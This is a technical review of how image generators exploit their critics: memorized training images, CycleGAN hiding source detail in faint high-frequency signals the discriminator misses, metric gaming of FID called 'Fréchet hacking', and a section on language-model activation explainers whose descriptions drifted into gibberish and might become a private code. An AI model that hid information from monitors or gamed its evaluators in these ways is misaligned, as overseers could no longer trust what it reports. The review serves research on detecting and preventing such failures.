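
### GANs trained on small datasets

Later GANs can train on much smaller datasets, and they do copy training images when the dataset is small enough. Feng, Guo and colleagues (*When do GANs replicate?*, 2022) trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 with their original procedures on subsets of 200 to 30,000 images of faces, flowers and bedrooms. They drew 1,024 images from each generator and counted an image as a copy if its pixels were close enough to those of some training image. On the smallest subsets, the generators produced almost exact copies. The share of copies fell roughly exponentially as the dataset became more complex, for both models and all three subjects.

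Pixel distance is usually a poor way to look for copies, because it misses those that are slightly shifted or recolored. Feng and colleagues chose it for this strictness, because they wanted to show that copying happens and a strict measure counts only unmistakable cases. Showing that a generator does *not* copy requires a looser measure, since a strict one would find no copying in almost any generator.

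They also asked people to rate the images. In three of the six combinations of generator and subject, ratings were high when the generator copied, fell on medium-sized datasets, and rose again on large ones. The other three showed only part of this pattern. A copy of a good photograph looks as good as the original, so human judges score it highly, as FID does, and an overseer who doesn't know the source can mistake plagiarism for good work.

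### Measuring distance to the training set

Between the extremes of replaying images and learning the distribution lies a generator whose samples are merely too close to the training data. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turned this idea into a test with three sets of images: the training set, held-out real images and generated ones. For each held-out or generated image $x$, let $d(x)$ be the distance to the nearest training image. The test estimates

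$$\Delta = \Pr\big[\,d(\text{generated}) > d(\text{held-out})\,\big].$$

A perfect generator has a $\Delta$ of 0.5, because its samples are no closer to the training set than any other fresh sample. A value well below 0.5 indicates copying. If a generator replays a training image 10% of the time and is otherwise perfect, $\Delta$ is 0.45.

A single value for the whole dataset can mislead, since a generator may copy some kinds of image and draw others so badly that they lie far from any training image. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the images into clusters and run the test in each. They also compared the test with existing measures on simple two-dimensional data. FID, precision and recall barely changed as a model went from fitting the data well to replaying its training points.

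They then tested BigGAN on three ImageNet classes: coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. Its samples were closer to the training images than real held-out photographs were, except when the generator ran at nearly full variety. This is not strong evidence of copying, because restricting BigGAN's random inputs produces cleaner but less varied pictures, and typical pictures have close neighbors in any large collection, even if the generator copied nothing.

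There were also only 50 held-out photographs per class, enough for just three clusters. With 1,000 held-out and 1,000 generated images, the generator that copies 10% of the time would score about 3.9 standard deviations below one half. With 50 held-out images, it would score only about 1.2 standard deviations below one half, no matter how many images it generated, and chance often produces a difference that size.

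*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that tests based on clusters can also miss copying, because a generator might copy in regions whose shape the clustering method cannot isolate, so that the copying averages out within each cluster. The paper offers another test that is guaranteed to find copying given enough data.

*Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) reports that BigGAN's CIFAR-10 images were closer to the training set than the photographs in CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set. Part of that gap could come from differences between the old and new photographs. Among the generated images nearest to the training set, the closer ones no longer looked better. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues therefore discarded near copies whenever they updated the generator, so it gained nothing by producing images closer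 to a training image than a set distance. This reduced copying, in many cases without making the images worse, but roughly doubled the training time.

### What a discriminator rewards once it knows the training images

With a finite training set, the ideal discriminator outputs 1 on each training image and 0 almost everywhere else, including on realistic new photographs. In practice, a network's output changes gradually with its input, so a discriminator that has memorized the training images also gives high scores to images near them. A generator trained to raise those scores then produces images closer to particular training images.

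Discriminators can memorize their training images. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, reports that its discriminators were over 98% accurate on ImageNet's training images but only 50% to 55% accurate on validation images, about the same as guessing. The paper argues that this is not a fault, because the discriminator's job is to distill the training data into a useful signal for the generator, not to generalize. The generator did not seem to copy training images, since those nearest to its samples looked clearly different. Shrinking the discriminator or randomly switching off some of its units, two common ways to limit memorization, made the results worse.

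The 50% figure puzzled readers. In an online discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, the original poster argued that a network that accepts only memorized images should score close to 0% on new photographs, while one that had learned what real photographs look like should score close to 100%. The poster tentatively concluded that the discriminator behaves more or less arbitrarily on images unlike those it trained on.

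Another participant suggested that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each training image and pushes the generator out of it, and that these regions shrink as training goes on. Without this push, the generator would copy the training images, because no discriminator can tell two identical images apart. Because it is kept away from the exact images, it learns the general patterns that connect them. The participant offered this as a guess and nobody in the discussion tested it, but it is an appealing explanation of how a critic that memorizes could train a generator that doesn't.

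The meaning of the 50% accuracy depends on which images it was measured on. The discriminator's loss was close to zero, so it must have rejected nearly all generated images. If the accuracy covers only unseen photographs, the discriminator accepted half of them. It could then still tell real from generated images fairly well, and it had learned something that carries over to new photographs. If the accuracy is an average over equal numbers of unseen photographs and generated images, the discriminator rejected nearly every unseen photograph, as would be expected from pure memorization. The paper's description fits the first reading better but doesn't settle the question.

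Privacy studies compare more directly how much the discriminator and generator retain of the training set. *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* (Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel, 2023) describes an earlier attack that uses a discriminator's loss to guess whether an image was in the training set. On a DCGAN trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, it identified just under 40% of the training images while wrongly flagging 20% of other images. After 200 passes, it identified almost all of them. An attack that used only the generator's samples identified 37% at the same false-positive rate.

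Olagoke and colleagues improved on attacks of this second type by training a new network to separate generated images from fresh real ones, much like the held-out critic of Gulrajani and colleagues. They prove that if a generator mixes copies of training images with perfect new samples, an ideal network of this kind is also the best possible detector of training images. In their experiments, generators leaked some information about their training data, but less than earlier work had reported for other kinds of model.

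Preventing the discriminator from memorizing the training set does not necessarily stop the generator from copying it. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) found that with too little data, the discriminator overfits and training breaks down. They prevented this by randomly altering the images given to the discriminator, and got good results from a few thousand photographs. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues tested a similar technique and found that it did not reduce copying by the generator.

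### Detecting copies from diffusion models

Diffusion models copy more readily. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found that Stable Diffusion, which draws images from text prompts, reproduced some of its training data, but a similar diffusion model trained on ImageNet showed no significant copying. Repeated images in the training data are a likely cause but can't be the only one, because models trained on small datasets copied heavily even when the data were unlikely to contain duplicates.

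A copy detector is itself a feature-based critic, because it has to decide when two images are similar enough. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, argue that any single measure of similarity misses some copies. Measures that compare structure are sensitive to cropping or changes of lighting, and measures of overall content can't distinguish an exact copy from an imitation of style. Their detector combines three sets of features, for small patches, overall content and texture. It flags one image as a copy of another if the cosine similarity of their combined features exceeds 0.938 (1 means that the features point in the same direction). A second threshold, on a weighted average of the similarities for the three sets, distinguishes near-exact copies from copies of style.

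Chen, Vice and colleagues evaluated it on about 1,200 pairs of images, of which only about 25 were near-exact copies. The generators were older models, the newest being Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the copied pairs, they searched the training set for each generated image's best match or took known examples from earlier studies, so the test would not include any kind of copy that existing searches can't find. Each pair without copying consisted of a generated image and a random training image of the same class. Such pairs are easier to rule out as copies than images that look very similar but weren't copied.

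Such resemblances are a particular problem in medical images, because scans of the same body part look alike even when they come from different patients. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) compares generated images with scans from both training patients and held-out patients, recording each real scan's highest cosine similarity to any generated image. If the generator copies, scans from training patients should tend to score higher. The held-out scans account for ordinary resemblance, but the comparison can't detect copied details that the features omit. If the features capture the body part and the angle of the scan but not a small scar, reproducing one patient's scar won't raise a generated scan's similarity to that patient's scan. The study computed features with three different networks, which helps only if one network's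 features capture a detail that the others omit.

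## Information hidden in translated images

CycleGAN is trained to translate images so that the output looks realistic and the original can be recovered from it. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) used a CycleGAN to turn aerial photographs into maps. They found that, as an unintended result of the recovery requirement, it also encoded details of each photograph in the map, in variations too faint to see. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

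### Realistic output and recovery of the source

CycleGAN learns from unpaired images. It receives a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, with no record of which map belongs to which photograph. One generator, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and a second, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. A discriminator $D_Y$ judges whether maps look real, with the usual GAN loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(F(x)))].$$

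A second discriminator does the same for photographs. These losses alone would allow $F$ to answer each photograph with a realistic map of somewhere else, so CycleGAN adds a cycle-consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\lVert F(G(y)) - y\rVert_1.$$

The cycle-consistency loss adds up the differences in pixel values between each image and its reconstruction. The generators minimize the realism losses plus $\lambda$ times this loss, where $\lambda$ is commonly 10. This is meant to ensure that a street in the photograph becomes a street on the map, on the assumption that $G$ could not otherwise restore it.

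The two demands conflict because photographs that differ in roof color or the position of trees can have the same correct map. If $F$ produced the same map for two photographs $x$ and $x'$, $G$ would return the same reconstruction for both, and its two errors would add up to at least $\lVert x - x'\rVert_1$. Perfect recovery therefore requires $F$ to produce a different map for every photograph, even where a cartographer would draw the same one.

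A map stored as a 256-by-256-pixel color image contains 196,608 values. If each value can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, the changes can carry about 39 kilobytes, enough for a decent compressed copy of a photograph with the same dimensions.

### Details that vanish and return

Chu and colleagues trained a network on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then translated a photograph from outside the training set that showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain gray on the generated map, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstructed photograph. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets. When they amplified local contrast in the generated map, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank.

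To find out where the information was, they added noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\lVert G(F(x)+z) - G(F(x))\rVert_1.$$

Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 out of 256 brightness levels raised $V$ nearly to its maximum, although the change to the map was invisible. JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction, but smooth noise, in which neighboring pixels change together, had little effect.

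Noise of three levels can't erase roads or buildings, so most of the recovered detail must have come from a much fainter signal. That signal must be mostly in the high frequencies, which are variations from one pixel to the next, rather than the low frequencies, which are gradual changes across a larger area. Independent noise contains both, but smoothing it removes the high frequencies and makes it nearly harmless. JPEG compression fits this explanation because it discards fine variation first.

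$V$ measures only how sensitive $G$ is, and a network could be sensitive to noise without receiving any message, so the evidence for a message is that the dots return. In *Augmented CycleGAN*, Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2018) found more evidence in a model that turned photographs of shoes into outline drawings and back. They gave the generators random numbers as an extra input, which were supposed to vary details such as the shoe's color. Different random numbers produced different shoes from a real drawing, but when the model had made the drawing from a photograph, all five random inputs they tried produced the same shoe. The model's drawing must therefore have specified the shoe's appearance.

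### How the second generator became more sensitive

Chu and colleagues next chose a target photograph and an unrelated map, and adjusted the map until $G$ turned it into the target. For virtually any starting map, changes too small to see were enough. Inputs altered imperceptibly to control a network's output are called adversarial examples. The cycle loss has nearly the same form as the quantity minimized when adjusting the map, so training $F$ amounts to teaching it to produce adversarial examples for $G$.

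$G$ is trained on the same cycle loss, so it benefits from the attack, whereas a network under attack would ordinarily be trained to resist. Suppose a dot is 100 levels darker than the roof around it, and the map carries it as a change of two levels. $G$ must amplify that change 50 times. If the realism loss pushes the change down to one level, $G$ can still recover the dot by amplifying the change 100 times. Chu and colleagues found that the changes needed to make $G$ produce a chosen photograph shrank during training, and they described $G$ as cooperating in the attack.

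The code was more than a faint copy of the photograph. Pasting a tree into a field in the photograph changed the map far beyond the tree, although the nearby changes were enough to reconstruct it. Pasting the tree in a second place produced another set of changes, and when both sets were added to the original map, $G$ produced both trees. But adding one set to the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree.

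### A second objective creates the pressure

In an ordinary GAN, a faint pattern that the discriminator ignores does not lower the generator's loss, so training does not particularly favor it. Adding a cycle loss makes training favor changes to the map that improve recovery of the original image and leave the realism loss the same. Even if the pattern raises the realism loss slightly, it can grow until strengthening it further would raise that loss more than it would lower the cycle loss.

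*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, introduces the case as collusion between learned models. The word describes the outcome well enough, but no intent was needed. Gradient descent only adjusted two networks to lower a loss they shared.

CycleGAN's discriminator is also poorly placed to detect the hidden signal, because it never receives a real and a generated image with the same content. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) makes this point and describes a CycleGAN trained to turn frames from a driving game into maps that label each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. In one example, the model labeled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly. The cycle loss, which was supposed to enforce a correct translation, therefore did not penalize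 the error.

The same mechanism can conceal missing objects. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks showing the positions of cell nuclei into microscope images. In a severe case, only one nucleus was visible in the image, yet the second generator recovered the original mask almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues suggest that missing nuclei barely affect the discriminator because the image still looks realistic without them.

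Hidden signals can also appear when the two collections don't differ in detail. Bashkirova and colleagues found them when translating images of one computer-generated actor into images of another, where each image has exactly one counterpart. Perhaps a faint code is easier to learn than the right translation.

### Whether discriminators can detect high frequencies

The discriminator may be unable to detect such fine patterns, or it may detect them but penalize them too little. *SSD-GAN* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues for the first explanation. Discriminators shrink an image in stages, and a smaller image cannot hold the finest patterns. These disappear if the network blurs the image before shrinking it, and otherwise turn into false coarser patterns. When Chen and colleagues altered the high frequencies of 1,000 real photographs, the average output of StyleGAN's discriminator hardly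 changed unless the altered band was wide.

This shows that the discriminator was insensitive, but not that shrinking was the cause. Suppose an image's columns alternate between $+a$ and $-a$ around gray. Averaging neighboring columns erases the pattern. But if a filter first subtracts each column from the one before it, the result alternates between $+2a$ and $-2a$. A rectified linear unit turns negative values into zeros, and averaging then leaves $a$. A network that filters before it shrinks the image can therefore preserve information about the pattern.

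Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, separated the two explanations experimentally. In natural photographs, high frequencies are also weak, so a discriminator that neglects weak frequencies will appear to neglect high ones, and vice versa. They therefore made artificial images with two equally strong bands, at roughly 10% and 80% of the highest frequency the image can hold. To study the discriminator alone, they replaced the generator with ten images whose pixels they adjusted directly, using feedback from a discriminator trained on ten real images.

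Both bands developed at about the same pace, whichever downsampling method the discriminator used. The remaining errors were between the bands, where the real images have little energy. On photographs of faces, the errors were in the high frequencies, which are weak in such images. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that discriminators have trouble with weak frequencies, and that high frequencies are a problem only because they are usually weak.

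Squared pixel error also gives little weight to weak frequencies, because squaring shrinks small errors relative to large ones. The segmentation distance gave little weight to small objects for the same reason. A discriminator computes something more complicated, but in these tests it had a similar bias.

Shrinking the image also does some harm. With face photographs, pixels guided by a discriminator that never shrank the image matched the originals at 28.1 decibels (higher is closer), compared with 24.2 to 25.5 for discriminators that did. All the shrinking methods left visible artifacts.

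Other researchers blame the generator. *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) argues that the structure of convolutional filters biases generators against high frequencies. Schwarz and colleagues found that this bias depends on how a generator enlarges its image. When they trained generators to reproduce given images, those that interpolated between pixels were slow to learn high frequencies. Those that inserted zeros learned high and low frequencies equally fast but left checkerboard patterns, which disappeared when an added loss gave weak frequencies more weight. CycleGAN's generator was evidently capable of fine detail too, since it produced elaborate fine patterns when its loss rewarded them.

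Schwarz and colleagues then tested whether a simple classifier could tell images generated by StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, from real ones using only a summary of each image's high frequencies. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They repeated the test after training StyleGAN2 further with an extra discriminator that judged the strength of each frequency.

| Images | Classifier accuracy, original | With extra discriminator | FID, original | With extra discriminator |
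|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

A critic built to look for the difference could therefore detect it easily, but training with the ordinary discriminator had not removed it. The extra discriminator also has a blind spot, because very different images can have the same strength at every frequency. It could flag a map with more fine variation than real maps contain, but not a message that uses only the amount found in real maps. Schwarz and colleagues did not test translated images. If their result carries over, CycleGAN's signal goes undetected mainly because it is faint.

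### Blocking the signal or giving it another route

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the map before $G$ reconstructs the photograph. Bashkirova and colleagues tried this, and also tried an extra discriminator that receives an original and its reconstruction in random order and predicts which is which. To measure how much information was hidden in the map, they rounded every pixel to the nearest color in the map's legend and recorded how much the reconstruction error grew. If $G$ used only the visible map, rounding would barely increase the error.

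| Method | Added error, driving scenes | Added error, aerial photographs | Label accuracy, driving scenes | Label accuracy, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% | 23.3% |
| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| With extra discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% | 24.1% |

Both remedies greatly reduced hiding but made the translations only slightly more accurate. A model trained on matched pairs reached 40.4% and 30.1%. Chu and colleagues had suggested that networks unable to hide information might learn more meaningful translations, and these results only weakly support that idea.

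Adding noise also reduces the amount of information that can be hidden in the image, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the hidden signal has a standard deviation of two brightness levels and the noise has one of eight, close to what Bashkirova and colleagues used. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, each value can still carry $\tfrac12\log_2(1+4/64)$, or about 0.04 bits. A whole image can then carry roughly a kilobyte, enough to record the positions of quite a few trees.

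Utz and colleagues compared noise with two filters, applied only to the images used for the cycle loss. One filter removed the highest 50% of frequencies, and the other was a network trained to remove noise. They then used the generated images and reconstructed masks to train a program to find nuclei. On real images, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false nuclei, was 43.3% with plain CycleGAN, 67.4% with the frequency filter, and 62.4% with the denoising network. Noise gave an average of 44.5%, but results varied widely between runs. Even with the frequency filter, the generated images did not fully match the original masks. The improvement came from the reconstructed masks, which now showed the nuclei that were in the generated images.

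Another approach is to store the missing information separately. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map's three color channels. Almahairi and colleagues used a separate code to record what the drawing of a shoe leaves out. Reconstructions then degraded less when they added noise to the drawing, and one generated drawing could produce many different shoes. The code removes the need to hide information in the drawing, but the loss doesn't prevent it.

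*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines both approaches. Its network separates the features that have no counterpart in the other collection, such as place names when it turns a map into a photograph, and passes them directly to the second generator. Faint noise added to the translated image disrupts any information hidden in the pixels. The method also made the model less likely to invent place names on maps or tumors in brain scans, which ordinary GANs add because the real images contain them.

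### Reconstruction through text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of cycle to language models. One model learns to describe another model's activations (the numbers that model computes internally) in words, and a second learns to recover the activations from the description. The reward depends only on the recovery and doesn't require the text to be readable, which matters if people use the descriptions to check what a model is doing.

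In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The gibberish was easy to notice, unlike CycleGAN's signal, because no critic penalized text that looked abnormal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both models on ordinary summaries, then penalize the describing model for drifting too far during later training. They have not seen hidden codes since.

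Two results suggest that the reconstruction depends largely on what the words mean. Deleting true statements from a description harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. In a test with a rhyming couplet, the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" throughout a description, then used the resulting change in the reconstructed activations to steer the original model. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time. The researchers still think that with enough optimization the descriptions would probably turn into a private code.

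## Image generators trained directly on a fixed feature score

CycleGAN's generators encoded information that their discriminators failed to detect, even though the discriminators kept learning throughout training. A fixed critic should be even easier to exploit. This was a minor concern with FID for years because estimating it takes tens of thousands of images, far too many for a single training step, so researchers mostly used it to compare finished generators. A practical way to train large generators on FID arrived only in April 2026. By then, researchers already knew that FID could fall a long way without visible improvement in the images.

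### The perceptual null space

FID sometimes ranks images differently from people judging which look better. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, traced much of this difference to Inception's training, which taught it to sort photographs into ImageNet classes. A single linear layer turns the 2,048 features FID uses into scores for those classes, so the features need to carry only information that helps tell the classes apart.

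ImageNet has no class for people or faces. To find out which parts of a generated face affect FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added one image to a set of 49,999 others and measured how sensitive the score was to each region of the new image. The sensitive regions were mostly outside the face, on seat belts, bow ties, academic caps and other objects that have an ImageNet class.

They then lowered FID by resampling a generator's images, without altering the images themselves. They generated 250,000 images with an ordinary StyleGAN2 (25,000 for dogs), gave each image a weight, and adjusted the weights to minimize the FID computed from the weighted mean and covariance. They then drew a new sample from these images, using the weights as probabilities.

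| Images | FID, random sample | FID, reweighted sample | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −5% |

The last column uses the same formula with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Among the faces, the images with the largest weights looked no better than those with the smallest, even though a 60% drop in FID would normally count as a breakthrough. Both groups contained realistic and flawed images in about equal proportions.

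Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call changes of this kind, which move FID without perceptibly changing the results, the perceptual null space of FID. It is roughly the reverse of a blind spot, because FID responds strongly to differences that hardly matter to anyone. (Some of the drop may be a real improvement of an unexciting sort, since the reweighted faces presumably come with a more accurate share of seat belts and bow ties.)

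Comparing more statistics of the same features would not have helped, because the problem was in the features. For faces, the reweighting also cut a kernel-based distance by 88%, even though that distance takes into account every moment of the Inception features, not just the first two.

A generator can also end up in the null space by accident. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) gave their discriminators the frozen features of a trained image network instead of raw pixels. This matched the previous best FIDs up to 40 times faster, in under three hours instead of five days, and set new records on 22 datasets. They proved that with ideal discriminators the generator is optimal exactly when real and generated images have the same distribution of features, so the guarantee does not cover anything the features leave out. They avoided Inception to keep the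 training features from resembling FID's too closely, but the network they chose, EfficientNet, had, like Inception, been trained to classify ImageNet.

Projected FastGAN, one of Sauer and colleagues' generators, had a much better FID on faces than earlier models. But Kynkäänniemi and colleagues report that in Sauer and colleagues' preference study, its faces tended to be worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared versions of the two generators with about the same FID and similar recall. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more visible distortions, and StyleGAN2 also scored clearly better on the distance in CLIP features.

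They attribute this to information about ImageNet classes leaking from the frozen network into the generator, which then reproduced the ImageNet-like details of the photographs too strongly. That seems likely, though ImageNet features are not necessary for a low FID. When Sauer and colleagues trained generators on pictures of churches using a frozen ResNet instead, a ResNet trained on captions led to an FID of 3.80, and one trained on ImageNet led to 4.40.

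### FD-loss

Every term in the formula for FID has a gradient, so FID could be used as a training loss. This is impractical because estimating a covariance matrix for 2,048 features takes far more than 2,048 images, and backpropagating through 50,000 images at every step requires too much compute.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by using one set of images to estimate the distance and a much smaller one to compute gradients. Their method, FD-loss, keeps running averages of the generated features. If $\mu$ is the mean of the features $\phi$ and $M$ is the mean of the products $\phi\phi^{\top}$, each new batch of 1,024 images updates them by

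$$\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}, \qquad M_t = \beta\,M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,M_{\text{batch}},$$

with $\beta = 0.999$. The covariance is $M_t - \mu_t\mu_t^{\top}$, and the loss is the Fréchet distance between these statistics and those of the real images. Training treats the old averages as constants, so gradients pass only through the current batch. If the running average of some feature is too low, for instance, the step adjusts the generator to raise that feature in the images it has just made.

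The large pool is essential. Yang and colleagues started with pMF-B, a small version of a one-step image generator, with an FID of 3.31. Estimating the statistics from only the current batch raised FID to 3.84. Storing the features of the last 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89, and using running averages lowered it to 0.81. Storing the features of 500,000 images gave a worse FID of 1.22, which they attributed to outdated features.

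FD-loss is a final training stage for generators already trained in the usual way. It has no discriminator and uses the real photographs only through their mean and covariance, computed once in advance. It can also make a slow generator fast. JiT normally removes noise over 50 steps, and when Yang and colleagues made its middle-sized version, JiT-L, remove it all in one step, it produced garbage with an FID of 292. Training on Inception features lowered the one-step FID to 0.77.

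The best one-step generators reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, better than the 1.68 for real photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The generated images score better because FD-loss adjusts the generator to match the mean and covariance of the *training* photographs, while the validation photographs are a separate sample. A memorized training set also scores better than the validation photographs for this reason.

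People were not fooled. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 participants, who looked at pairs of nine-image grids and chose the one with the higher visual quality. Voters preferred the generators trained with FD-loss to the same generators without it, so the training did improve the images. But they preferred real photographs to the best generator in the study, which had an FID of 0.77. (The generators in the study had trained on the features of three networks. Those with an FID of 0.72 had trained on Inception alone, and no one put them to a vote.)

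### Training features and test features

To see what FID was missing, Yang and colleagues measured Fréchet distances with six networks. Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional classifiers. DINOv2 learned without labels, MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP and CLIP learned to match images with text. Because the raw distances differ greatly in scale, they divided the generated images' distance from the training set by the real validation images' distance from it for each network. A ratio of 1 means that the generated images are as close to the training set as the validation images are. They call the average of the six ratios FDr⁶, and this report calls it the six-network score.

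The table shows results for pMF-B trained on different features. Each row is a generator, and each column is a network used to test it. Lower scores are better.

| Trained on | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | Six-network score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No FD-loss | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
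| ConvNeXt | 0.98 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP and Inception | 0.53 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 8.66 | 6.83 | 13.75 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

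Training on one network's features always helped most on that network. Training on Inception features cut the Inception ratio by 76% but the CLIP ratio by only 10%. Every ratio in that row still improved.

FID can also favor the worse generator. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP features made the Inception ratio worse than it had been without FD-loss. Anyone judging by FID would have rejected all three generators, but Yang and colleagues found that generators trained on the newer networks drew objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID.

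The six-network score is an average, and SigLIP and CLIP dominate it because their ratios are by far the largest. Before training, SigLIP contributes 5.2 of the 13.7 points and Inception only 0.3. When a generator is trained on three of the six networks, the score also partly measures what the generator was trained to optimize. CLIP is the only network that Yang and colleagues never trained on. Its ratio fell in every row, but it was still 9.81 in the last one, far from 1.

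After training with Inception features alone, JiT had a better FID in one step than the original model had in 50, but a worse six-network score. For the smallest version, JiT-B, FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76 while the six-network score rose from 15.65 to 22.48. The two larger versions showed the same split. Compared with the original model running in one step, however, FD-loss greatly improved both measures. JiT-L's one-step six-network score, for example, was 215 before training and 12.9 after.

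Generators that already worked in one step allow a fairer test, and both of their scores improved. Training the largest pMF on Inception features alone lowered its FID from 2.29 to 0.72 and its six-network score from 6.87 to 4.86. Training it on features from three networks gave a six-network score of 1.89.

With stronger optimization, better Inception-based scores no longer mean better images. In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on these scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. Its Inception Score reached 660, against 232 for real validation images, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its six-network score rose to 50.66, and the images had unnatural colors and obvious artifacts. Yang and colleagues compare this to language models over-optimizing a reward model.

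### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues named this problem Fréchet hacking in *AdvFD* (August 2026). It occurs when the distance a generator trains on keeps improving while its images, or the distances measured with other networks, stagnate or get worse.

In their simplest demonstration, they froze the generator pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, only to lower FID. The noise was plainly visible and made every picture worse, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. Heusel and colleagues found that random noise raises FID, but the learned pattern presumably shifted the images' features toward the averages for real photographs.

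Gao and colleagues also tracked JiT-B as it trained on Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. This is better evidence of over-optimization than the comparison with the 50-step original, because the generator produced images in one step at both points and only the amount of training differed. However, the evidence comes from one generator over one stretch of training, and the 8.5% decline is modest.

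### Features that adapt to the generator

To fix this, they add a network whose features keep changing. The generator trains on these features as well as the fixed features of SigLIP, Inception and MAE, while the added network trains to maximize the Fréchet distance between real and generated images. The generator and this network take turns training, as in a GAN, but the network outputs a list of features for the Fréchet formula to compare instead of a score for each image.

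The network has an easy way to cheat. If it multiplies all its features by $c$, the distance grows by a factor of $c^2$ without exposing any new difference between the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this with whitening. If $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the real images' features $\psi(x)$, the distance uses

$$\bar\psi(x) = C^{-1/2}\,(\psi(x) - m),$$

plus a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The real features then always have mean zero and variance one in every direction. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 2 on real images, and its average on generated images is off by 1. After whitening the gap is 0.5. If the network doubles the feature, the standard deviation becomes 4 and the error 2, so the gap is still 0.5. *Fisher GAN* rescales its critic's gap for much the same reason.

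Whitening was essential. The table shows Gao and colleagues' results for JiT-B. The held-out score is the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, none of which was used in training.

| Training of JiT-B | FID | Six-network score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss with three fixed networks | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| With adaptive features, no whitening | 10.69 | 58.50 | 40.54 |
| With adaptive features and whitening | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
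| With an ordinary patch discriminator instead | 0.90 | 5.57 | 8.90 |
| FD-loss for longer, to match the running time | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |

The patch discriminator, which classifies small areas of an image as real or generated, also learns as the generator trains. It slightly lowered FID but made the held-out score worse, so learning during training was not enough to improve the held-out score.

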